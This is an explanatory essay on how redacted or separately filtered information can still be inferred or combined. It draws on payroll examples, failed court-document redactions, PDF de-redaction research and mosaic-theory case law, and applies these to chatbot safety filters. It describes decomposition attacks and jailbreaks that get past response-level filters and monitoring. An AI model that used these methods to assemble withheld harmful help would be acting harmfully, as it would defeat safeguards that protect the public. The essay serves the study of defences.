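# Partly redacted AI answers and harmful information assembled from harmless-looking pieces

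## Why deleting words may not delete information

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, and some of the people asking want to do harm. Developers train their models to refuse those people and also run filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A milder measure is *redaction*, which means removing or covering parts of a text before others see it. In *span-level redaction*, a system deletes only the words or passages of a model's answer that it judges unsafe and sends the rest. This is appealing because much technical knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, an explanation of how locks fail is useful to both locksmiths and burglars, so refusing to give one turns away locksmiths too.

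Filters and redaction work on text, but developers want to withhold information. They therefore need to know how much a reader can still learn from an answer after a system has removed passages from it, and how much a reader can learn by combining several answers that each passed a check separately. Government statisticians met both problems in published tables well before chatbots existed, and a small payroll can show how they arise.

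### Two pay examples

Suppose a firm publishes the salaries of its three employees and blacks out one of them.

| Employee | Salary |
|---|---|
| A | 52,000 |
| B | (blacked out) |
| C | 61,000 |
| Total | 171,000 |

The two visible salaries add up to 113,000. Subtracting that from the total leaves 58,000, which is B's pay. The redaction removed every trace of that figure from the table, but readers can still work it out from the total.

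*An Improved Formulation of the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression* (Daalmans and de Waal, 2010) describes statistical offices' standard remedy, a second round of deletions. After removing the sensitive values, the office removes further values so that nobody can recalculate the sensitive ones. Here the firm could black out A's salary as well. An outsider would then learn only that A and B together earn 110,000. But A, who knows what A earns, can still subtract that from the total and find that B earns 58,000.

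The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British official statisticians, gives a less artificial example. A survey table groups households by the number of people in work, and only one sampled household has six or more. Deleting that row would probably not protect the household, because readers are likely to know how many households the survey covered and can calculate the missing figure. The guidance recommends merging the top categories or rounding the counts. Both methods give every reader a less detailed table, including readers with no interest in the household.

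Suppose a team of five has an average pay of 60,000. One person leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the firm publishes a new average of 58,000 for the remaining four. The five earned 300,000 in total and the remaining four earn 232,000, so the person who left earned 68,000.

Neither average reveals anyone's salary by itself. A mean of 60,000 could come from five people on 60,000 each, or from a manager on 140,000 and four staff on 40,000. A careful clerk who checked either figure without seeing the other would release it. But someone who knows the size of a group, and its average income with and without one member, can work out that member's income. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing, and the documentation of OpenDP, a software project for privacy-protecting statistics, describes the same calculation as a simple attack.

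Rounding both averages to the nearest thousand would have helped protect the leaver's pay, because a reader could then have worked out only that it was between about 63,500 and 72,500. The reader would still have learned that the leaver earned more than the average.

### Three ways to fail

People tend to call all of these bad redactions, but the faults differ and so do the repairs.

The most basic fault is that the deleted data is still in the file. If the firm had drawn a black rectangle over B's salary in an electronic document, the digits might still have been there underneath. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?*, advice from Britain's data protection regulator, warns that electronic files can keep redacted content out of immediate view and that marker pen can fail to cover words on paper. The US Court of Federal Claims' *pdf file redaction best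 practices* gives a similar warning about a highlighting tool whose black box "merely hides the data". Better software fixes this, and examining the file before release can reveal the problem.

A reader may also infer the deleted item from what remains, as with B's salary. Searching the file for hidden text won't reveal this problem, because the file contains none. The checker has to work out what the visible part implies, which is harder, and guess what the likely readers already know.

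Separate releases may also reveal information when combined, as the two averages did. Even a careful reading of one document will miss this problem. To catch it, the checker needs to know what else has been released and who can combine the pieces.

British law makes nearly the same distinctions. Section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* forbids the national statistics authority, with listed exceptions, to disclose information that identifies a person. It counts a person as identified if their identity is specified in the information, or if a reader can deduce it from the information, either alone or together with anything else already published. The match is loose because the statute concerns identities, and "specified" covers visible names as well as redacted ones. Still, the definition covers disclosures that a check for forbidden words would miss.

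If a system deletes the unsafe words from a language model's answer before sending it, leftover data is the smallest risk. A much bigger risk is that readers can infer what was deleted, because prose explanations are redundant and often give a missing step's purpose before it and its result after it. The risk that readers will combine information from several answers is greater still, because a model will answer as many questions as a person asks.

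### Where the filter sits

In a simple deployment, an input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block the model's answer before it reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of filter as versatile and widely used, but weaker against people who try to defeat them.

Input and output filters both have weaknesses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an output filter, points out that an input filter never sees the model's answer, which can drift into operational detail even when the request is harmless. The HaloGuard filter therefore gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of being unsafe as the model produces it, so that the system can cut the answer short. An early version, trained on conventionally organised data, had learned to judge the request rather than the answer, and it correctly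 handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A service that uses an output filter can either hold text back until the filter has finished, which makes users wait, or show the words as they come, in which case it cannot recall what it has already sent.

A *response-level filter* judges one request or one answer without regard to any others. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, is a clear example. It handles each request independently, and its last check determines whether the model's finished answer may be released to the user.

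A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. If it works, the model produces a forbidden answer that an output filter can look for. A *decomposition attack* instead gets help with a harmful task through separate requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests miss this because they check only whether a single answer was permissible. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) observes that the requests need no trickery because each is harmless on its own.

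The *International AI Safety Report* lists task-splitting, also called a decomposition attack, as a jailbreak technique. That is defensible if "jailbreak" covers every way round a safeguard, but it blurs a distinction that matters for defence. Examining single answers more skilfully should catch more of the other jailbreaks, but it cannot reliably catch a decomposition attack, because honest users ask the same questions and receive the same answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ambiguity is in the request and that better classification of the request alone will not remove it.

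A defender can use *stateful monitoring*, which judges a request together with earlier requests from the same conversation, account or group of accounts. Its success depends on grouping the right requests. Sun and colleagues note that an attack can get through if the monitor splits one attacker's requests across several histories. If it groups requests from unrelated people, their innocent questions may look sinister together, and it will refuse some of them.

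A legitimate request that a safeguard refuses is a *false block*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built against jailbreaks. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. A newer one flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, when the team ran it in the background on live requests. Some of those requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so these figures are upper limits on false blocks. But with so much traffic, even a small percentage matters, so a developer cannot simply make a filter stricter until it catches everything.

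### Harm compared with what?

*Residual harm* is the usable help toward a harmful act that remains in an answer after redaction. Neither the number of deleted words nor a log entry marking the answer as redacted measures it. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, encountered this measurement problem with biology assistants. The study recorded whether safeguards allowed an answer, added a warning, redacted it or refused it, and then tested whether automated judges could tell what the delivered text still contained. Judges from three model families gave 7,200 verdicts on answers kept separate from the earlier tests. None of the judges met the standards the study had set in advance, so Mahato does not claim that any safeguard removed dangerous content. Developers also cannot assume that removing step-by-step detail makes an answer safe, because *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found unsafe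 answers among those without such detail.

Even a reliable judge of a text's content could not tell from the content alone how harmful the text is, because harm depends on how much more the reader can do after reading it than before. If the firm's payroll officer reads B's pay table, the redaction has failed completely, but the officer learns nothing, having typed in the 58,000. A rival trying to hire B away would learn a good deal from the same table.

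Researchers use *uplift* to mean what a person can do with a model's help beyond what they could do without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure it as performance with the model divided by performance without it, when a determined person still has search engines, open documents and ordinary software. They criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because it usually stops once the model produces something harmful, without checking whether a person could have used the text or quickly found it online. Glukhov and colleagues apply the same idea to information by comparing how strongly an asker believes the right answer before and after questioning a model.

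The baseline can change the meaning of a result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Without the internet-only group, the study could not have shown how much the models contributed to the score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week, in-person trial with a similar baseline. Both groups could search the web, and the organisers blocked language models for the control group on its laptops and on the network.

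That trial used models without safety classifiers, so it measures what the models can add when their answers are unfiltered. To measure residual harm, a study would need another group that received the redacted answers. The difference in results between this group and the people with no model would be the residual harm, and the difference between this group and the people with full answers would show how much the redaction achieved.

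Developers' rules use the same comparison. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The result depends heavily on which tools count. Vaccaro and colleagues specify conventional tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related term, marginal risk, as the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models or other technologies. An answer might provide much more help than a search engine but almost no more than a model that anyone can download. Under the broader definition, each new release could look harmless compared with the previous one while the help available to a malicious person kept growing.

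An answer made up entirely of public facts can also add risk. The Government Analysis Function tells statisticians to ask whether a table would give an intruder anything they could not very easily find elsewhere, but it also warns that public information is not necessarily free of risk once someone has put it in a table. Both pieces of advice hold because finding, choosing and arranging facts takes work. Repeating a fact from the first page of search results saves the reader a minute, but forty public facts picked correctly out of several hundred papers and set in order might save a novice months.

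## Failed redactions in court files and an intelligence brief

In December 2025 the US Justice Department published a court document with the most basic of these faults, text that looked deleted but was still in the file. The document was among its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. President Trump had signed a law on 19 November giving the department 30 days to publish those records, and the first release came on 19 December. Within days, readers recovered the text behind some of the black boxes with ordinary software.

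In a letter to Congress on the day of the release, the Department of Justice (2025) said that 187 attorneys did the first review, another 25 checked its quality, and federal prosecutors in New York did a final review. The reviewers had to remove more than 1,200 names of victims and relatives. But the department also posted documents on the website that were already public before the law, without the serial numbers it gave to newly collected files.

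The faulty document probably belonged to this older group. *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, a CNN report by Cohen, traces it to a lawsuit that the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands brought against Epstein's estate. The attorney general's office appears to have made the defective redactions itself, in an amended complaint that it filed in February 2021. The complaint became an exhibit in a related case in March 2022, with the defective redactions still in place. The Justice Department then posted the whole docket of that case. The text had been recoverable from a public court record for almost five years by the time social media users noticed.

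The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* blamed federal officials and suggested they had drawn black boxes instead of using Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool. But the exhibit it described came from the same Virgin Islands litigation, so Cohen's account of who made the mistake is better. The Justice Department did publish the file, though its reviewers could easily have missed the problem because the paragraph looks properly blacked out on a screen.

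A later release caused much more damage. On 2 February 2026 the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media items, blaming "technical or human error". Victims' lawyers had told a New York judge that names and other identifying details were visible in thousands of places. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo reported for the Associated Press in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) that the department had taken down nearly everything the victims and their lawyers had flagged, and a substantial number of documents its own staff had found. The department promised to remove newly flagged documents promptly and to repost redacted versions, ideally within 24 to 36 hours. On the same day, the part of the website that had held public court records stopped working.

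In many of these cases, nobody had covered the name or photograph at all, so the failure had nothing to do with software. But the AP's reporters also found boxes with recoverable text underneath, and names struck through with lines too thin to hide them. Some names were blacked out in one version of a file and visible in another. Cohen found that the department was not responsible for one badly redacted document, but it may have been responsible for others, because Sisak and colleagues do not say who drew the boxes that failed.

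Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials", which taken literally is ten items in every million. That is hard to reconcile with the department's withdrawal of several thousand documents from a release of millions of pages, even if some of those documents turned out to be fine. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Tells Lawmakers Epstein File Redactions Complied With Law* (2026) covers a further letter, dated 14 February, in which the department defended its decisions about what to withhold.

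### How often covered text stays in the file

The same thing had happened in a prominent case seven years earlier. On 8 January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, responded in a court filing to Special Counsel Robert Mueller's claim that Manafort had lied to prosecutors. Fleishman (2019), in *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump’s Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data*, attributes the failed redactions to Manafort's lawyers. According to CJR's *Thank you to everyone who can’t redact documents properly* (2019), Guardian reporter Jon Swaine noticed that the words were still there behind the black bars.

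Michigan Public (2019) described three exposed passages. One concerned an accusation that Manafort had lied about giving polling data to an associate whom Mueller had connected to Russian intelligence. Another concerned a possible meeting in Madrid between Manafort and the associate. The last concerned a third party who may have had Manafort's permission to use his name with Trump. Readers could see the lawyers' exact words, but could not tell from them whether the accusations were true.

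Such cases make the news because of who is in them. Timothy Lee, then a researcher at Princeton, searched 1.8 million documents from PACER, the US federal courts' online records system, to find out how common failed redactions were in ordinary litigation. He published the results in *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011). A PDF, the usual format for these documents, can store a page as a list of drawing commands, with separate commands for the text and for any black rectangle on top of it. Lee's software looked for such rectangles and then checked for text beneath them.

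About 2,000 documents had redaction rectangles. The software picked out a few hundred that seemed to have text underneath, and Lee confirmed 194 failures by hand. About 130 of these came from commercial disputes, in which companies had tried to hide sales figures and other trade secrets. Others exposed medical information, addresses, or the names of witnesses and jurors.

Those 194 documents are about 0.01% of the collection, but nearly 10% of the documents with rectangles. Blanche's figure, like the 0.01%, is a share of everything published. The 10% is more relevant to a person whose name is under a rectangle, because it is roughly how often the rectangles failed.

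Lee's collection was not a random sample, and his software could not detect failures in scanned paper documents. He therefore did not calculate a total for PACER, which reportedly held about 500 million documents, but he thought thousands of them, and probably tens of thousands, contained failed redactions. In a follow-up, CITP Blog's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), he argued that this was no reason to restrict public access to the roughly 99.9% of documents that contained nothing sensitive.

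Failed redactions are also a small part of the privacy problem in court records. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, counted 16,811 unredacted Social Security numbers in documents filed in November 2013. Only 314 of them, just under 2%, were still in the file after someone had tried to redact them. Most of the rest were apparently in plain view.

The problem persisted for at least a decade after Lee's study. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) searched RECAP, a public archive of PACER records that by then held about ten million documents. They found 710 documents with text still under the redaction boxes, many of which covered whole paragraphs. The archive probably includes much of what Lee searched, so comparing the two counts does not show whether lawyers have improved. The team also tested 11 popular redaction tools, chosen from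 the first pages of web search results, and found that two left the full text in place. A clerk could have used either tool as intended and still published the text it was supposed to remove.

### One word in the President's Daily Brief

The other nine tools did remove the text. The US government had also removed the redacted text from an August 2001 issue of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary for the president, which it declassified in April 2004 for the commission investigating the September 11 attacks. One sentence reported what a member of the militant group Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told a foreign intelligence service about a planned attack. A black mark covered the word identifying the service's country.

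David Naccache, a cryptographer, saw the page on television over Easter and gave it to Claire Whelan, a graduate student at Dublin City University, as a puzzle. She solved it in under a week. The redaction mark was still as wide as the word it replaced. Different words have different widths in most typefaces, so the width of the mark limits which words could fit.

Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, reports that a dictionary search found 1,530 words that would fit. A program that analysed grammar reduced these to 346, and a quick human reading left seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, reports that the software alone narrowed the list to seven. Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" because they thought Ukraine and Uganda were less likely to have had such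 information.

The visible text supports them more strongly than either report mentions. The word before the gap was "an", which doesn't fit "Ukrainian" or "Ugandan" because both take "a". The other four words are odd descriptions of an intelligence service. A system that cuts passages out of a chatbot's answer can easily avoid leaving a gap whose width hints at the missing text, but it will leave small words like "an" behind unless someone thinks to remove them.

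The researchers told Markoff that they had high confidence in the result. Their reasoning is good, but neither report mentions any confirmation from the government. The researchers were also fairly confident about a second document, a Defense Department memo on who had helped Iraq adapt civilian helicopters for military use, for which the most likely answer was South Korea.

Naccache accepted that the method produces too many candidates to manage when more than two or three consecutive words are missing, and he called whole blacked-out paragraphs "impossible to tackle". One intelligence expert told Butler that rumours about which words probably fit might do as much damage as releasing the full text. That concern is reasonable, since a wrong guess can implicate an uninvolved country or person.

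### Letter positions in PDF files

Naccache and Whelan worked from an image of a page. A PDF that still contains its text records the position of each visible character far more precisely than the eye can see. Bland and colleagues showed that these positions can reveal information about deleted characters. Most of the tools they tested removed the text but left some or all of this information in the file. Even the tools that converted the page to an image preserved the approximate width of the gap.

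To measure the leak, the team simulated redactions in *New York Times* articles, so that they knew the right answers. They measured it in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so 13 bits are enough to pick one name out of about 8,000. An American surname carries about 13.1 bits of uncertainty, after accounting for some surnames being more common than others. In the worst case, the redacted file leaked 12.2 of those bits, and someone who always guessed the most common surname that fitted would have been right about 81% of the time. Even with the safest of the ordinary fonts and formats, they would have been right 28% of the time. With a typewriter-style font, in which every character has the same width, the leak fell to 2.7 bits because the gap revealed only how many letters were missing.

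Real documents were much harder. The team tested 778 redactions from records released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports by government inspectors general, and the Digital National Security Archive, a scholarly collection of US government documents. They used a list of about seven million names and variants for the first two collections, and lists of countries, nationalities and acronyms for the archive.

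| Collection | Redactions tested | Nothing on the list fitted | Exactly one entry fitted | Median number of fits, where any fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act releases | 711 | 382 | 3 | 494 |
| Inspector general reports | 58 | 39 | 0 | 1,081 |
| Digital National Security Archive | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the researchers "effectively deredact hundreds of real-world PDF redactions". On these figures, only eight were narrowed to a single candidate. For the rest, a successful search cut millions of possibilities to hundreds or thousands. That is a real loss of secrecy, but naming a person would still require more information.

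Even a short list of matches can mislead, because other names may fit the gap when the true name was never on the starting list. Bland and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 17% of the name redactions. Only about 45% of the redactions produced any matches, so more than a third of the resulting lists may have left out the right name. The team therefore describes its method as ruling names out and does not claim that it discovers them.

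Two court filings allowed a check of the method because the hidden names were still in the files. The method returned 24 candidates for one name and 210 for the other, and both lists included the right name. But the right names were only the 14th and 127th most common on their lists, so a reader who guessed the most common name would have been wrong both times.

The archive did so much worse than the other collections because there are only a few hundred countries and nationalities to choose from. A redacted name would have the same weakness if readers knew it belonged to a member of Congress, or to one of 40 people in an office. A colleague of the person whose name was redacted could need very little help from the file, much as employee A could work out B's salary when an outsider could not. An agency that tests a redaction by asking whether a stranger could undo it therefore overlooks better-informed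 readers.

### The index to the Maxwell deposition

Readers could recover redacted information from the deposition of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell without measuring anything. She gave the deposition in 2016, in a defamation suit, and a federal court released it in October 2020. GBH (2020) reports that the two sides began arguing over the redactions in July and were still revising them the day before the deadline. The judge then approved one side's proposals and ordered a few more redactions.

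But the transcript came with an alphabetical index of its words, including the redacted ones. The sensitive entries were blacked out, but their positions in the alphabet and their page numbers were still visible. Journalists at *Slate* used these to identify many of the missing names.

The identifications in Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* (2020) varied in how well they were supported. In one case, the redactors had missed an instance of the name in the body of the deposition, which confirmed the identification. In another, a visible street name in a lawyer's address shared an index entry with a redacted name, which is also strong evidence. A third rested on two redacted words whose alphabetical positions suited a first name and a surname, and which the index listed on the same four pages. Above the Law names five more people without giving comparable evidence for each. A correct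 identification shows only that someone mentioned the person in the deposition, which is not evidence of wrongdoing.

In *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (Schneier on Security, 2020), the security specialist Bruce Schneier observed that most earlier redaction failures had come from placing black bars over digital text. The technique used to reverse-engineer the deposition's redactions would have worked equally well on paper. Schneier thought at first that it was new, then added that scholars had used a similar one in 1991 to recover the Dead Sea Scrolls.

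### What tools and guidance can fix

Leftover text is the easier problem to fix, because working software removes it. Lee wrote to the judge who chaired the federal courts' rules committee and recommended that the courts automatically check every new filing for it. The Epstein exhibit shows why the check should happen at filing. Once the Virgin Islands complaint was on a public docket, every later copy had the same flaw.

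The US National Security Agency's guidance goes further, according to Lee and to Bland and colleagues. It advises authors to replace the sensitive words with meaningless filler in the original word-processor document before making the PDF. The PDF then never contains the secret, and its layout depends on the filler, not the original words. Bland and colleagues consider this the most secure option. It would also have helped with an index like Maxwell's, if someone had compiled the index after making the replacements.

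People redacting a document often cannot follow this advice. The Justice Department did not write the Virgin Islands complaint. An agency that alters the layout of a court record or an old memo also gives readers a reason to doubt the rest of it, and some legal rules forbid such changes. Lee suggested a proper redaction tool for people who lack the original or need to keep the layout, but the usual tools leave a gap as wide as the text they remove.

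Turning the page into an image is a common compromise. It destroys hidden text but only partly obscures the width of the gap, which can help identify a missing name. In a test on ten passages, Bland and colleagues found that the names on a long list produced an average of 2,017 different widths in the original format and 252 after conversion to an image at an ordinary resolution. Naccache had likewise concluded from the Daily Brief that blotting out words and rescanning the page "is not a secure practice". Lee advised against printing a document, marking it by hand and scanning it, because nobody can then search or copy the parts meant to be public.

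Official advice has sometimes missed the problem or made it worse. Bland and colleagues say that the Australian Cyber Security Centre checked several places where Acrobat's redaction feature might leave data and wrongly concluded that nothing leaked, because it had not considered the positions of characters. In January 2004, a few months before Naccache and Whelan presented their work, the US State Department told its staff to switch from Courier, a typewriter-style font, to Times New Roman. Markoff notes that this made blacked-out words in the department's documents easier to identify, and that nothing suggests the department knew.

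When the wording and layout have to stay as they are, the remaining defence is to delete more. Bland and colleagues state flatly that redacting a name from a PDF is not secure, and recommend removing the whole line where possible. That claim overstates their own results, since only three of the 769 names they tried were narrowed to a single candidate. It is still a sensible rule for protecting an informant whose colleagues can list the suspects. Lowering the Bar's *Another Lesson About Redaction* similarly concludes from the Maxwell case that anyone who redacts an indexed document may have to remove much of the index as well.

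Some people oppose redacting more text. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who campaigned against excessive government secrecy, told Markoff that agencies already withheld many kinds of information improperly. Other experts on the Freedom of Information Act feared that agencies would use the Daily Brief result as an excuse to release even less. Blacking out more of a sentence protects the source but also hides whatever else the sentence said, and outsiders can't tell which of these the agency intended.

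No tool can determine how much to delete. Fixed-length filler would have hidden the width of the missing word in the Daily Brief, but the sentence would still have described an Egyptian militant talking to "an" intelligence service, and a well-informed reader might have guessed the word without a computer. Deleting a name correctly from one file also doesn't remove it from others. The Justice Department published the same record twice with a name blacked out in only one version.

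## The legal argument that harmless facts can add up to a secret

An agency that cannot control what its readers already know may also withhold harmless items. US government lawyers defend this with the *mosaic theory*, which holds that an agency may withhold a harmless item if an adversary could combine it with others to learn a secret. In the example of the two pay averages, the firm would publish the first and withhold the second.

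In *The Mosaic Theory*, the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a description, since insignificant facts do sometimes become significant in combination. But lawyers usually use it to argue for withholding information, and its being true in general may be a poor reason to withhold a particular fact.

### What three courts accepted

Victor Marchetti joined the CIA in 1955 and signed an agreement not to reveal classified information without permission. He resigned in 1969, and in March 1972 he sent an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The CIA went to court to stop him, and in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the agreement. According to the same court's later decision in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, the injunction covered classified information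 that Marchetti had acquired in his job.

In a passage of the Marchetti opinion that later courts kept quoting, the judges wrote that the importance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". They concluded that courts were ill-equipped to review decisions about what to classify, and so would not second-guess secrecy labels that the government had already applied. That is a more modest claim than saying an agency may withhold a fact nobody had thought secret.

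But those labels were negotiable. The government demanded 339 deletions from a book Marchetti later wrote, and the CIA reduced that to 168 after talks with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

The word "mosaic" appears in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over two programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. One programme monitored electronic signals, and the other obtained copies of telegrams entering or leaving the country. The NSA searched the signals and telegrams for names on its watchlists, which at various times included about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages, and the government refused to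 confirm or deny it for any of them.

The court explained how several such answers could be useful together, even if each seems harmless alone. If a foreign organisation had written to ten of the plaintiffs over different circuits, and learned whose messages the NSA had picked up, it could work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring. The judges therefore found a "reasonable danger" that the answers would expose state secrets, and said that courts owe the government's secrecy claims the "utmost deference". The trial judge had been willing to order answers about the telegrams because congressional committees had already revealed so much about that programme. The appeals court overruled him, and without the answers the plaintiffs could not prove their case.

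The Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that researched ways to control human behaviour. It ran from 1953 to 1966 and included giving people drugs such as LSD without their knowledge. John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, requested the programme's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government documents. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts but withheld the names of all the researchers, of whom there were at least 185, and of 21 of the 80 institutions where they had worked.

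The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom a statute allowed the CIA to protect. It also let the CIA withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer who learned where the research took place could often deduce who had done it. It said the agency's director could withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might help someone identify a source.

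That inference is plausible, but it does not explain which institutions the agency chose to name. The CIA had asked the institutions for permission and named the 59 that agreed. A university's consent has no bearing on how easily an outsider could identify a researcher there. The one affidavit that the Supreme Court quoted in support concerned a different harm, damage to the agency's relations with the institutions. In response to the complaint about inconsistency, the Court said that the director, not a judge, had to weigh the benefits of each disclosure against its risks.

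Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed only with the result and called the protected class "boundless". He wrote that almost anything in the CIA's files, including road maps and telephone books, might help an observer discover where the agency gets its information.

### The rule on compilations

The executive branch has its own, more limited rule. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how US officials classify information. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the order's usual standards for classification. Under those standards, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, the official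 must leave it unclassified.

The order was still in force in August 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, issued a notice under it on 17 August, and wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules. No other order appears to have replaced it since.

Suppose an agency has a staff directory and a separate list of which departments use which rooms. Under the compilation rule, it could publish both and classify a merged version, provided it could explain what the merged version revealed and why that was dangerous. Under the mosaic theory, it could withhold the directory itself because an outsider might merge it with the list.

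The compilation rule therefore restricts the public less, but it may also protect less. If both lists are public and merging them takes an afternoon, classifying the merged version delays an adversary by only an afternoon. An agency with a serious secret would do better to classify one of the lists from the start. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US classification practice, advises officials to classify only information that they can keep from an adversary, which is difficult when every component is public.

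### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government went to court over an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland, a freelance writer, said he had pieced together from public sources. He had written it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Officials told the editors that the article contained "restricted data", a category of secret nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to rewrite it without that material.

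The magazine refused. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told the officials he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily have uncovered what they described as perhaps the country's most important secret, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March. He then suggested that a panel of journalists and scientists negotiate with the government over what to delete. The news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* says the magazine's lawyer rejected this too, because the editors considered their right to publish non-negotiable. Warren granted a preliminary injunction later that month.

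The government argued that publication would help more countries acquire thermonuclear weapons. The magazine replied that the workings of the bomb were no longer secret and that everything in the article was already public. Warren wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". That danger is a good reason for caution if the article would have given a weapons programme something it could not have assembled itself, but a much weaker one otherwise. The parties disagreed about whether it would have.

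Some evidence on this point emerged during the appeal. In a talk broadcast by MPR (1979), Knoll said that Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, had published an article on thermonuclear weapons after spending a week in public libraries. Manning had not been in contact with the magazine, whose editors learned of the article only when it appeared and then submitted it to the court. The court order forbade Knoll to tell his audience whether the article was accurate.

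According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, several other publications printed stories about the bomb during the appeal, and the government eventually dropped the case. An injunction against one magazine made little sense once others had published. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government could suppress an article assembled from public facts, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article.

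The later stories are imperfect evidence that anyone could have done the same using a public library, because officials suspected that scientists had leaked information to some of the writers. But one person quoted in the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* attributed errors resembling Morland's to the writers' use of the same public materials. Manning's week in the libraries better supports the magazine's case, although the court order kept the public from learning how much he had got right.

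The lawsuit itself created risks. When government lawyers asked the court to end the injunction, they also asked it to protect some of their secret filings, which they described as more sensitive than Morland's article. By demanding particular cuts, the government showed anyone who saw the list which parts of an amateur's work it took seriously.

### Where the argument can fail

The mosaic theory justifies withholding an item only if the item combines with others to reveal a secret, an adversary holds those others, and withholding the item prevents the inference. These conditions are rarely as easy to check in intelligence cases as in the payroll example, where the two averages together reveal the leaver's salary, the firm knows that it published the first, and most readers have no other way of finding the figure.

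It is easy to accept in general that harmless items can combine to reveal a secret, and the idea can also count against the government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported versions of a mosaic approach to surveillance, which considers how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it gathered. But an agency has to show that the particular item combines with others and what the result would be, because otherwise it is only saying that any fact might matter to somebody. The D.C. court showed this fairly well in *Halkin*, where one can follow the steps from a list of intercepted people to a list of monitored circuits.

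It is harder to establish whether an adversary holds the other items. *Halkin* is again a strong case, because a foreign government would know which plaintiffs it had contacted and how. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court relied on a hypothetical observer who knew much about the research. Such people probably existed, but the argument becomes too easy to make if an agency may always assume that a reader has every piece except the one being withheld. A chatbot developer is slightly better placed, since it can look up what its model has told an account, though not what the user has read elsewhere.

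The third premise is often the weakest, as *The Progressive* shows. Withholding an item prevents an inference only if the adversary cannot get the item, or an adequate substitute, some other way. If Manning's article was accurate, suppressing Morland's would have done little to stop a government that had physicists and access to a library. Scientists who examined Morland's article thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could reach the same result from public documents, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of statements from the case.

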